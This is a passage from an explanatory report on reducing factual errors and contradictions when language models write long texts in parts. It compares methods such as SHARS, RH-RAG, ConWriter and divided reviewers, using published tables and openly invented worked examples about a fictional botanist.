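| MInference | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 15.8 |

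MInference makes the model attend to fewer tokens of a long input, and LongWriter is the version of Llama that Bai and colleagues trained to write long texts. AdaCAD, which adjusts word choices to follow the source, has the same average as chunk-and-merge, so the higher average can be reached without dividing the text. But chunk-and-merge raised the score for the last fifth of the text from 0.64 to 0.75, while AdaCAD left it unchanged.

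The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports inconsistent one-pass scores. Elsewhere it gives two other sets for Llama at this article length, with averages of 0.68 and 0.75, so the average could have improved by anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.09. The improvement in the last fifth looks more reliable, because its one-pass score was between 0.62 and 0.67 in all three sets.

The cause is harder to identify. The method shortened the input as well as dividing the work, since Llama never received more than 2,048 tokens of the article at once. It may have read the chunks more accurately than the whole article. The model also wrote the final summary by merging shorter summaries, so the last fifth comes from a merging step rather than from a separately written section. The paper doesn't give the length of the merged summaries, and shorter ones could have left out the weakest details.

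Two more conditions would separate these effects. The first would divide only the output, by having the model write each part of the summary separately while seeing the whole article every time. The second would reduce only the input, by giving the model a shortened set of passages and having it write the summary in one pass. If the second condition did as well as chunk-and-merge, the benefit would come from giving the model less to read.

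### When the parts grow

For writing from memory, SLAQ has to be weighed against the biography experiment in which GPT-4o's career passages were just as accurate after 400 words of other text as after 100. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because GPT-4o is much larger than the models in SLAQ and may handle several topics at once better. The biography task also didn't dictate which facts to include. And the experiment couldn't detect a drop in accuracy that occurs within the first 100 words.

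Suppose, then, that dividing a text does help a little. Whether the reader ends up with fewer errors depends on how long the parts become. Take the 1,000-word biography of Ilves again, with five topics and 12 facts per 100 words. Let the model get 95% of its first 12 facts on a topic right, 90% of the next 12 and 80% of any after that. In 200 words it states 24 facts on a topic, of which

12 × 0.95 + 12 × 0.90 = 22.2

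are right. In 500 words it states 60, of which

22.2 + 36 × 0.80 = 51

are right. To include an effect of load, let accuracy fall by a further two percentage points after the first 24 facts of any output. The parts don't see one another, so each starts afresh.

| Plan | Facts | Errors without load | Errors with load | Precision with load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1,000-word text | 120 | 9 | 10.9 | 90.9% |
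| Five 200-word parts | 120 | 9 | 9 | 92.5% |
| Five 500-word parts | 300 | 45 | 48.6 | 83.8% |

All these rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If the total length stays at 1,000 words, dividing the text avoids about two errors. If each part grows to 500 words, the text contains more than four times as many errors as the one-pass version, and a higher share of its facts are wrong. The extra errors come from the added detail on each topic.

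Much smaller overruns would cancel the gain. In this example, three extra facts per part, or about 25 extra words, bring precision back down to that of the one-pass text. Overruns of that size are likely. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, requests for fewer than 500 words averaged 294, and GPT-4o wrote 358, about 22% too many. The same percentage overrun would add 44 words to a 200-word part. The model therefore writes slightly too much when asked for a short text, even though it writes too little when asked for a very long one.

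The longer version contains about 251 correct facts, compared with 109 in the one-pass text, so someone who plans to check every statement might prefer it. But a writer who wants fewer errors has to limit the length of each part, and allow a part to be shorter when the model knows little about its topic. AgentWrite's planning prompt instead requires at least 200 words for every part.

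## Dividing the text and checking each part

Dividing a text prevents few errors by itself, but it lets a program intervene after each part. The program can fetch evidence on the next topic, have the model rewrite a faulty passage, or end the text if the model has nothing reliable left to add.

A program can also check a text after the model has finished it. Checking each part during writing keeps the model from building later passages on rejected ones, though the biography experiments found that few errors carried over. It also lets the model replace rejected material with other facts, whereas deleting errors from a finished text only makes it shorter.

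### Rejecting sentences during writing

SHARS (segment-wise hallucination rejection sampling) checks a text as the model writes it, without looking anything up. Each segment is a single sentence, much smaller than a section of a report. Li, Channing and colleagues introduced the method in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. The steps and most of the figures below come from PaperNotes' unofficial summary of the paper.

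1. The model writes the next sentence.
2. The detector splits the sentence into facts, pairs each fact with the person or thing it concerns, and writes several questions that the fact would answer.
3. The model answers each question several times. If its answers disagree too much, the fact fails.
4. SHARS keeps a sentence if all its facts pass and discards it if they all fail. If only some pass, the model writes a new sentence from those.
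5. The model continues from the accepted text. Writing stops when the model ends the text, reaches the length limit, or produces a set number of fully rejected sentences in a row.

If the rejections come at the very start, the model in effect gives no answer. Otherwise, it stops after the facts it could give consistently.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

The detector measures disagreement with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before comparing them. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), by the Oxford group behind the method, shows answers from Llama 2 70B that differ in wording but go into one group because they mean the same thing. If p(C_i) is the total probability of the answers in group C_i,

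H = −Σ p(C_i) × log p(C_i).

When the probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can stand in for them. Suppose a model answers three questions about Marta Ilves, the invented botanist, ten times each. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 0.5, the results might be:

| Question | Answers | Semantic entropy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did Ilves study? | Tartu 9, Riga 1 | 0.33 | keep |
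| When did Ilves join the garden? | 1958 5, 1961 3, 1959 2 | 1.03 | reject |
| Which medal did Ilves win? | Aster Medal 10 | 0 | keep |

Grouping by meaning matters for the first question. If the nine correct answers came in three wordings, three times each, the entropy calculated from the wordings alone would be 1.31, and the detector would reject a true fact. The method's main weakness is that it misses errors the model repeats consistently. In the third question, the model names the medal every time, so the false fact passes even though no source mentions it. *Embedding Trust* (2025) similarly says of a related measure that if a model has learned from faulty material, agreement between its answers shows only that it reproduces that material consistently.

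For long texts, the original procedure, as *SeSE* (2025) describes it, uses a program to split the text into claims, write questions for each, ask the model again, and average the entropy over the questions. SHARS pairs each fact with its subject, because a question such as "What did she win in 1972?" could be about anyone. It also prompts the model to give all valid answers, because a question with several right answers, such as where Ilves worked, can make a well-informed model look uncertain.

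*Beyond Semantic Entropy*, by Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, points out that semantic entropy also ignores how similar the groups are to one another. In the table, for example, 1958 and 1959 count as no closer than 1958 and 1990 would. The paper also finds that semantic entropy becomes less effective as one-sentence answers get longer.

Even the improved detector is only moderately good. On FactualBio, a set of biographies, its AUROC was 72.9%, compared with 66.2% for ordinary semantic entropy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 50%. Detectors trained for the purpose can do much better. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, 2025) reports an AUROC of 90% for them on long texts, compared with 71% for semantic entropy.

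### What SHARS gained and what it cost

The main results are for Qwen3-32B on FActScore's biography prompts with no length limit. SHARS ran with two settings, one favouring content and the other precision. Self-Endorse is an earlier method that also checks for consistency between a model's outputs.

| Method | Requests answered | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
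| Ordinary writing | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, more content | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, more precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

Declining to write about obscure people raises the average precision of the remaining texts, but this can explain only part of the gain. Even if the ordinary texts about the people SHARS declined to cover contained nothing true, leaving them out would raise the average from 52.4% to 56.1% at the first setting and 63.3% at the second, well below what SHARS achieved.

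The refusals affect how much information readers get. If the fact counts are averages over answered requests, 100 requests yield about 965 supported and 876 unsupported facts with ordinary writing, 1,087 and 390 with the first setting, and 915 and 255 with the second. The first setting therefore gives readers more correct information and fewer errors than ordinary writing. The second reduces errors further but gives slightly less correct information than ordinary writing.

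SHARS also raised precision by 16 to 24 points for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. It raised precision from 53.1% to 80.6% for a model already trained for factuality with another method, FactAlign. Li and colleagues also tested SHARS on LongFact, where it answered every request. All the tests were in English.

In a separate comparison, SHARS answered 91.8% of requests when it rewrote partly correct sentences but only 54.4% when it didn't, because it then had to discard all of those sentences and often produced no answer. Without rewriting, precision was only four points higher (73.5% against 69.4%) and writing took 60% longer.

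Li and colleagues present SHARS as a way to stop errors from snowballing, but their comparison of two versions suggests that this isn't its main benefit. The standard version temporarily leaves a discarded sentence in the prompt while the model writes the next one, so that the model moves on to new content. The alternative removes the sentence and tries again with more randomness. With rewriting switched on, leaving the sentence in gave higher precision, 69.4% against 64.8%. If false sentences strongly encouraged further errors, this version should have done worse, unless the benefit of moving on outweighed the harm.

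Filtering could therefore account for most of the gain. Researchers could test this by letting the model finish a text, applying the same detector to every sentence, deleting the facts that fail, and asking for more facts until the text contained as many as a SHARS text. If precision were the same, checking during writing would have no special advantage.

PaperNotes estimates that this checking takes roughly 10 to 50 times as much computing as ordinary writing, because the model has to answer so many questions. If a sentence contains four facts and the model answers three questions about each fact five times, it has to write 60 short answers. Even so, SHARS reached the same precision as Self-Endorse with a third to a half of the computing.

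### A checker that relies on the model's own uncertainty

Semantic entropy may be least effective at detecting errors that follow other errors. Chakrabarti measured it on claims that a web search had failed to support and compared the first error in a run of errors with those directly after it.

| Model | First errors | Later errors | Drop | Number of first / later errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% | 763 / 4,588 |
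| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% | 737 / 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 34% | 708 / 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% | 650 / 1,448 |

A fixed threshold would therefore tend to miss a larger share of the later errors, which are also more numerous. If a checker caught 60% of first errors and 40% of later ones, it would catch 969 of Qwen3-8B's 2,098 errors, or 46%. A developer who had tested it only on first errors would expect it to catch 60%.

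However, the figures cover only false claims, and a detector must separate false claims from true ones. True claims late in a text may also have lower semantic entropy, for example because the established topic leaves fewer plausible answers. If so, a lower threshold for later sentences could restore much of the checker's accuracy. Chakrabarti doesn't claim to have compared detectors directly and leaves that test open.

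The result is still a reason to check early. A program that tests each sentence as the model writes it can catch the first in a series of errors, when the model's uncertainty is highest.

Asking the test questions in a separate conversation that leaves out the draft should help when the model can give the right answer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often rejected their own false claims when asked about them separately. This method can't help when the model has learned something false or gives the same wrong answer every time. Catching these errors requires information from outside the model, such as documents or another model with different knowledge.

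### Fetching and checking evidence for each section

RH-RAG (Singh, 2026) combines writing in sections with retrieval and a separate checker. It is meant for organisations that can't send confidential documents to an outside company, so it uses small models that run locally.

The system starts with summaries of large blocks of the source documents, each 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long. A planner uses these summaries to produce an outline with search terms for each section. To write a section, the model receives the section's outline entry and five passages retrieved with those terms. It also receives a summary of the previous section in a sentence or two and a running summary of the whole text so far, but not the full text of earlier sections. Singh reports that including all the earlier text made longer documents worse, but gives no scores for this comparison.

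The checker splits the finished section into claims and retrieves five passages for each. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another then labels the claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted. The section passes if

coverage = supported claims / all claims ≥ 0.8.

If a section fails the check, the program searches again for evidence on the failed claims, and another model call corrects or removes them. This can happen up to three times. A section of 25 claims can pass even if the evidence doesn't support five of them. If one of those five is false, it could enter the running summary and reach every later section.

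Singh tested the system on books, financial reports and US court cases. The table gives Mistral 7B's scores on two measures of faithfulness, SUMMAC and AlignScore, in that order. Higher scores are better, but neither is a percentage of correct facts.

| System | Books | Financial reports | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, simple retrieval | 40.9 / 72.9 | 41.4 / 72.4 | 40.2 / 71.2 |
| One pass, two-level retrieval | 46.3 / 71.3 | 43.2 / 73.1 | 44.7 / 72.6 |
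| Sections, no checker | 41.7 / 73.3 | 42.8 / 74.2 | 41.4 / 73.7 |
| Sections with checker | 47.6 / 76.7 | 48.7 / 78.5 | 47.5 / 78.3 |

Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to showing the effect of division alone. Writing in sections instead of one pass raised AlignScore by one or two points but lowered SUMMAC in all three domains, by up to 4.6 points. (According to the paper's appendix, every stage improved both measures on financial reports, but these figures contradict that.) Adding the checker then raised SUMMAC by about six points and AlignScore by three to five. The improvement over one-pass writing therefore comes mainly from checking.

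Even the second and third rows differ in more than whether the text is divided. The version in sections also has a planner and summaries of earlier text, and it retrieves new passages for each section. A fair test would give the one-pass writer the same outline and all the same passages. It would also include a one-pass version with the checker, because the checking procedure doesn't require sections.

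The checker may help less than the scores suggest. Like the checker, SUMMAC tests whether the source implies each sentence, so rewriting a text until it passes the checker is likely to raise its SUMMAC score too, even where both are wrong about the source. GPT-4o alone had a higher AlignScore on books than the full system (79.1).

*CA-RAG* (Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan, 2026) focuses on finding the right evidence for each section. The system writes data-sharing agreements for education, finance and healthcare, and a missing clause in one can matter more than an awkward sentence. A search for "third-party transfer" might return general passages about sharing data, so CA-RAG adds related requirements to the search, such as audit trails, retention periods and incident-reporting procedures. The model then writes each section from the scenario, the heading, six retrieved passages and the list of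 requirements, without a summary of the other sections.

The longer searches found somewhat better evidence. With six passages per section, the share of relevant passages rose from 52.7% to 56.9%, and the share of known relevant passages found rose from 54.0% to 59.5%. The effect on the finished agreements was small:

| System | Required clauses covered | Compliance score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
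| Ordinary retrieval | 75.9% | 0.657 |
| Requirements in the writing prompt only | 78.7% | 0.668 |
| CA-RAG | 77.8% | 0.673 |

Telling the model which clauses to include worked about as well as searching for evidence on them. The difference between the two systems was not statistically significant on a combined score for compliance and similarity to a reference agreement. All the systems wrote section by section, so the study didn't test whether dividing the text helped. It also measured whether the agreements were complete, not whether their statements were true.

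Neither study compares writing in sections with writing in one pass from the same evidence. Writing in sections may still make retrieved passages easier to use. Ten sections with six passages each require up to 60 passages, and a model may handle six at a time better than all 60 at once. As with summaries written in chunks, that benefit would come from the shorter input rather than from dividing the text.

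### Filtering claims without writing in sections

A model can also filter out doubtful claims before it writes the final text. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to do this with a method called calibration-aware generation. The model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable. It then writes the answer in one pass, keeping what the reliable steps support and dropping or softening the rest.

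To produce training examples, the researchers used VeriScore to check the claims in each reasoning step through web searches. A step counted as reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then revised the original answers to remove or weaken material from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the revision raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 judged that 96% of the revised answers added nothing new. The searches were needed only for training, and the finished model estimates reliability itself.

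The scores in the table are averages over five collections of long-answer prompts. Like F1@K, they combine precision with the number of supported facts. "Abstention" refers to earlier methods that train a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong.

| Model | Original | Abstention | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 |
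| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |

The largest gains were in biographies, where Llama's score rose from 48.2 to 61.1. A second round of training, in which a stronger model guided the weaker one, raised Qwen3-8B's average further, to 70.6. The combined scores don't show how much of each gain came from better precision, but the low scores for abstention do show how much a model loses by refusing to answer at all when it knows part of the answer.

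These results can't be compared directly with those of SHARS because the tests and scores differ, but they show that a model can filter its claims without dividing the final text. SHARS works with an existing model but must generate many extra answers for every sentence. Calibration-aware generation requires training first but then shortens writing time by up to 37%.

### Fewer errors or more content

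Any filter that makes mistakes will delete some true facts along with false ones. Take a text with 90 true facts and 10 false ones, and a checker that rejects half of the false facts. How much the text loses depends on the share of true facts that the checker accepts:

| Subject | True facts accepted | True facts left | False facts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 95% | 85.5 | 5 | 94.5% |
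| Poorly documented | 60% | 54 | 5 | 91.5% |

These rates are invented, but they show that precision can rise even when many true facts are lost. In the second case, it rises although the checker removes 36 true facts and only five false ones. A stricter threshold increases the loss. When Singh raised the required coverage from 0.8 to 0.9, the checker began to reject valid claims in legal texts because their specialised wording did not appear in the retrieved passages.

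These tests are especially likely to flag accurate local cultural detail as wrong. A wedding custom known in a few villages may appear in no document the checker can find, so it fails a test based on retrieval. It may also fail a test based on semantic entropy, because a model that has seen little text about the custom will answer questions about it inconsistently even when its first answer was right. The cliché about filter coffee in every South Indian household would probably pass both tests. Either test could therefore lead to removing the custom and keeping the cliché, which would leave fewer apparent errors but make the text less convincing to readers from the region.

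A less strict rule would delete only claims that the evidence contradicts. RH-RAG's checker already labels these separately, but its coverage score counts them the same as claims for which it found no support. The less strict rule would keep claims about undocumented customs, but it would also keep most inventions, since sources rarely contradict something nobody has written about.

Another option is to keep the doubtful claim and mark it as uncertain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to do this in long answers and report fewer incorrect statements without a loss of coverage. The trained models marked the specific point in doubt, while untrained ones tended to hedge vaguely. In a factual article about a region, an editor can use such a note to ask a resident about that exact point. In a story, the note would usually break the narration, so the doubtful details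 would have to go on a separate list for a local reader to check before publication.

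## Contradictions and repetition between separately written parts

A checker that reads one part at a time can't catch contradictions between parts. If one section of a biography gives 1958 as the year someone took a job and another gives 1961, at least one is wrong, but the checker never compares them. Such contradictions are more likely when the model writes each part without the text of the others.

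### When every part passes its check

Suppose a program writes the biography of Marta Ilves, the invented botanist, in isolated parts. It retrieves separate evidence for each part and checks the part against that evidence.

| Part | Statement | Evidence for that part | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | Ilves was born in 1931 | Encyclopedia: born in 1931 | supported |
| Work at the garden | Ilves joined the garden in 1958 | Staff newsletter: joined in 1958 | supported |
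| Research on mosses | Ilves joined the garden at the age of 30 | Obituary: joined at 30 | supported |

Every part has a factual precision of 100%, but the three statements can't all be true, because someone born in 1931 was at most 27 in 1958. Any two of them are compatible, so a program that compared every pair of statements would miss the conflict.

A term can also change meaning between parts. If "the collection" means 4,000 moss specimens in one part and the garden's entire herbarium of 90,000 in another, both figures may be right, but a reader will conclude that the collection grew more than twentyfold.

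Checking each part of a text separately for contradictions leaves most pairs of facts uncompared. A text of 300 facts contains 44,850 pairs. If it has five parts of 60 facts each, only 8,850 of those pairs, or about 20%, lie within a single part.

*ReportLogic* (2026), which evaluates the logic of research reports, describes real cases in which details plausible in their own section broke constraints on the whole report. *LiveResearchBench* (2025), another test of research reports, scores consistency across the whole report separately from factual accuracy.

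### Contradictions in one-pass texts

Models also contradict themselves when they write in one pass. *Lost in Stories* counted consistency errors in stories that models wrote from 2,000 prompts. GPT-5 with reasoning made 0.11 errors per 10,000 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.52. Two systems that write in several steps, SuperWriter and DOME, made 0.67 and 1.03. These figures don't show the effect of writing in parts, because the study didn't compare either system with the same model writing in one pass.

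The true rates are probably higher than the measured ones. When the researchers planted 1,000 errors in 200 other stories, their automatic checker found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. If it performs equally well on natural errors, the true rates are about 1.6 times as high as measured. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found only 17% of the planted errors.

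Contradictions often appeared far from the original fact. The average distance was 30% of the story's length for conflicts over dates and times, and 31% for geography. In a story with five equal parts, two statements that far apart always fall in different parts, so the model needs access to the earlier fact when it writes the later part. For confusions about the narrator's perspective, the average distance was only 5%, so a check within each part could catch many of them.

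### Writing in order and in parallel

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of showing the model the earlier parts, using the ordered and parallel versions of AgentWrite. GPT-4o rated the 120 texts on six qualities, including these four:

| How GPT-4o wrote the texts | Coherence | Clarity | Breadth and depth | Reading experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 95.2 | 93.8 | 78.1 | 86.7 |
| AgentWrite, in order | 93.3 | 89.6 | 83.1 | 85.8 |
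| AgentWrite, parallel | 88.5 | 86.9 | 80.6 | 83.3 |

Coherence was 4.8 points lower for the parallel version than for the ordered one. Only 58 of the texts were divided, so this is a difference of about 0.4 points per divided text on the original five-point scale. The gap in overall quality was 4.6 points for requests of 2,000 to 4,000 words and 6.6 points for longer ones.

The result supports showing the model its earlier text to get smoother prose, but it is little evidence about whether the text is true. The instructions to GPT-4o defined coherence as clear structure with smooth logical connections and did not mention contradictions. A well-organised article could therefore get full marks for coherence even if it gave two different founding dates or repeated the same wrong date throughout. The accuracy ratings don't settle whether the text is true either, because GPT-4o gave them from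 memory.

AgentWrite shows the model the earlier parts, but Bai and colleagues noticed that its texts still sometimes restated earlier paragraphs or kept adding summaries. When the model writes each part without seeing the others, repeating a fact also creates more chances for contradiction. If five parts each give Ilves's year of birth, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all five are right only 77% of the time.

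### Copied errors and visible errors

Showing the model its earlier text helps it stay consistent, but can also make it repeat a mistake. Writing each part without showing the model the others prevents this copying but allows the parts to disagree. Suppose two parts both state the year Ilves joined the garden, and the model has an 80% chance of getting it right each time it generates the year without copying. In the first row below, the second part always copies the year from the first. In the second row, the model generates the year independently for each part.

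| Arrangement | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong | Wrong statements per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second part copies the first | 80% | 0% | 20% | 40 |
| Parts are independent | 64% | 32% | 4% | 40 |

The two arrangements produce the same number of wrong statements, but copying makes the text look more reliable, while isolation turns most of the errors into contradictions that a careful reader could notice. Isolation doesn't help when the model gives the same wrong year every time, and semantic entropy has the same limit.

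### Reviewers who read only a portion

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) measures how well models find contradictions between distant sections. It tests reviewing, so it doesn't show how often separately written parts contradict each other. It is relevant here because a program that checks a text part by part is in the same position as Fukui's divided reviewers.

Fukui used four documents: a fund prospectus, a software licence agreement, and specifications for a clinical platform and a cloud system. Each contained four planted contradictions, 16 in total. In the licence agreement, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration and another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo, though neither clause was wrong by itself.

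In one arrangement, a single reviewer received the whole document. In the other, five copies of the same model each reviewed certain sections, and the system combined their findings into one report. Each model reviewed the faulty documents 40 times in each arrangement, which gave 160 chances to find a contradiction. A judge model with an answer key decided whether the report identified each contradiction. The reviewers that split the document also received clean versions 24 times, with four checks for false alarms each time.

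| Model | Found by one reviewer | Found by divided reviewers | False alarms, divided reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning off | 77.5% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning on | 76.9% | 26.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Grok-4 | 78.8% | 0% | 0% |
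| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 1.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |

Every model that could find the contradictions in the whole document lost at least two thirds of that ability when the work was divided. Opus 4.7 with reasoning kept the most of it, but also raised at least one false alarm in 6 of its 24 reviews of clean documents. Fukui interprets the pattern across the Claude models as a greater tendency to report problems, because their ability to tell faulty documents from clean ones did not rise steadily. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for single reviewers, so some of the single reviewers' advantage could also come from a greater tendency to report problems.

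The original test was seriously flawed because the section labels used to assign the reviewers' reading came from an older experiment and didn't match the documents. Fukui corrected the labels for two documents and repeated the test using Opus 4.7 with reasoning turned off. The single reviewer found 87.5% of the contradictions and the divided reviewers found 15.0%, so the wrong labels don't explain the drop.

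The transcripts raise another doubt about the cause. In one run, an agent's private notes compared at least four sections of the licence agreement and explained how they all favoured the same party. A reviewer who had read only one portion could not have done this. In several transcripts, the agents also discussed an absent colleague at length. Some of the loss may therefore come from how the group worked, as well as from what each reviewer could read. The scoring also covered only the first 8,000 characters of each report, so it could miss findings near the end of a long one.

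Despite these problems, the study is strong evidence against relying on separate checks to find contradictions between parts. Even when reviewing the whole document, the nine capable models missed between a fifth and two fifths of the planted contradictions.

### Shared lists of facts

A writer can try to prevent contradictions by giving the model a list of established facts with every prompt. *ConWriter* does this for stories. One part of its memory holds things that should stay fixed, such as the rules of the story's world and the characters' attributes. Another records events, relationships, the timeline and unresolved plot threads.

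Before each scene, the program lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must not change. It then checks the draft against the list and has the model rewrite the sentences that conflict. Only accepted scenes can update the memory.

The table gives consistency errors per 10,000 words, with each entry averaged over 20 stories. DOME also uses an outline and a memory, but its checks are less extensive.

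| Model | Minimum length requested (words) | One pass | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3,000 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 12,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3,000 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12,000 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3,000 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 12,000 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

ConWriter matched or beat one-pass writing in every row, but DOME was sometimes worse, so a memory alone doesn't guarantee fewer errors. These rates are also based on very few errors. The published averages imply that Qwen3.5-Plus made exactly one error in its 20 shorter one-pass stories and one in its 20 ConWriter stories. The rate fell by 79% only because the ConWriter error happened to be in a story nearly five times as long.

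The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more convincing. There were roughly ten errors in the one-pass stories and only one with ConWriter, even though the one-pass stories were shorter. Removing ConWriter's memory of events and relationships brought the number back to about ten and raised the error rate from 0.13 to 0.75, but the stories were also almost twice as long. Removing the checks on each scene had a similar effect on both the error rate and the length, so the test can't show how much the memory contributes.

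A shared list makes a text consistent with the list, even where the list is wrong. For a factual article, each entry would need a source, and the list would have to record disagreements between sources, such as the two years given for Ilves's arrival at the garden. It could also define terms such as "the collection". For a family story in Urdu, the list could give the correct kinship term for each pair of characters, which would help with one of the most common cultural errors. But if a term on the list were wrong, every scene that used it would repeat the mistake.

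### Running summaries in research reports

A summary of the earlier parts takes up less of the prompt than their full text, but it may leave out a date or figure that a later part contradicts. RH-RAG uses such summaries, but Singh did not measure their effect on contradictions.

*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from research agents, which search the web and write reports. The paper's own agent writes one section at a time, and for each section the model receives the titles, summaries and subsection structure of the previous ones. A final step tidies the references and figure numbers but doesn't compare statements across sections.

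The researchers had GPT-5.2 look for contradictions in reports on 100 tasks and converted the number found into a score out of 100. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, their agent scored 76.2, the lowest of the nine systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ordinary web search scored 84.0, and the commercial agent Manus 1.6 scored highest, at 92.4.

Writing in sections may not have caused the contradictions, because the agent also added charts and images and followed a different research process from ordinary Claude. Ma and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. But the scoring counts contradictions per report, so longer reports would show more of them even if the rate per word stayed constant. Still, the result suggests that section summaries don't reliably prevent contradictions.

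The software company LangChain solved a similar problem by dividing only the research. According to LangChain's *Agent Architecture*, an early version of its research agent had several agents write sections in parallel. This was fast, but the reports were disjointed. In the later version, one model writes the whole report after the agents finish their research. LangChain gives no figures for the improvement.

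### Reviewing the whole document

A final review can find contradictions that the earlier steps missed, but finding one doesn't reveal which statement is wrong. In the Ilves biography, a reviewer could see that the birth year, the starting year and the age don't fit together, but would have to go back to the sources to learn that the newsletter's 1958 is the mistake. A model that edits the text only to make it consistent might change the correct age instead.

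A review also corrects more errors when the parts are written independently. In the earlier example with an 80% chance of recalling the year, both arrangements produced 40 wrong statements per 100 texts. Suppose a reviewer finds 75% of the contradictions, about the rate of the better single reviewers in Fukui's test, and resolves each one correctly from the sources. The number of wrong statements then falls from 40 to 16 if the parts are independent, but stays at 40 if the year was copied from one part to another, because there are no contradictions to find.

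This benefit applies only to facts that appear in more than one part, and most details in a biography appear once. To check details that appear only once, a program could compare the model's repeated answers, as SHARS does.
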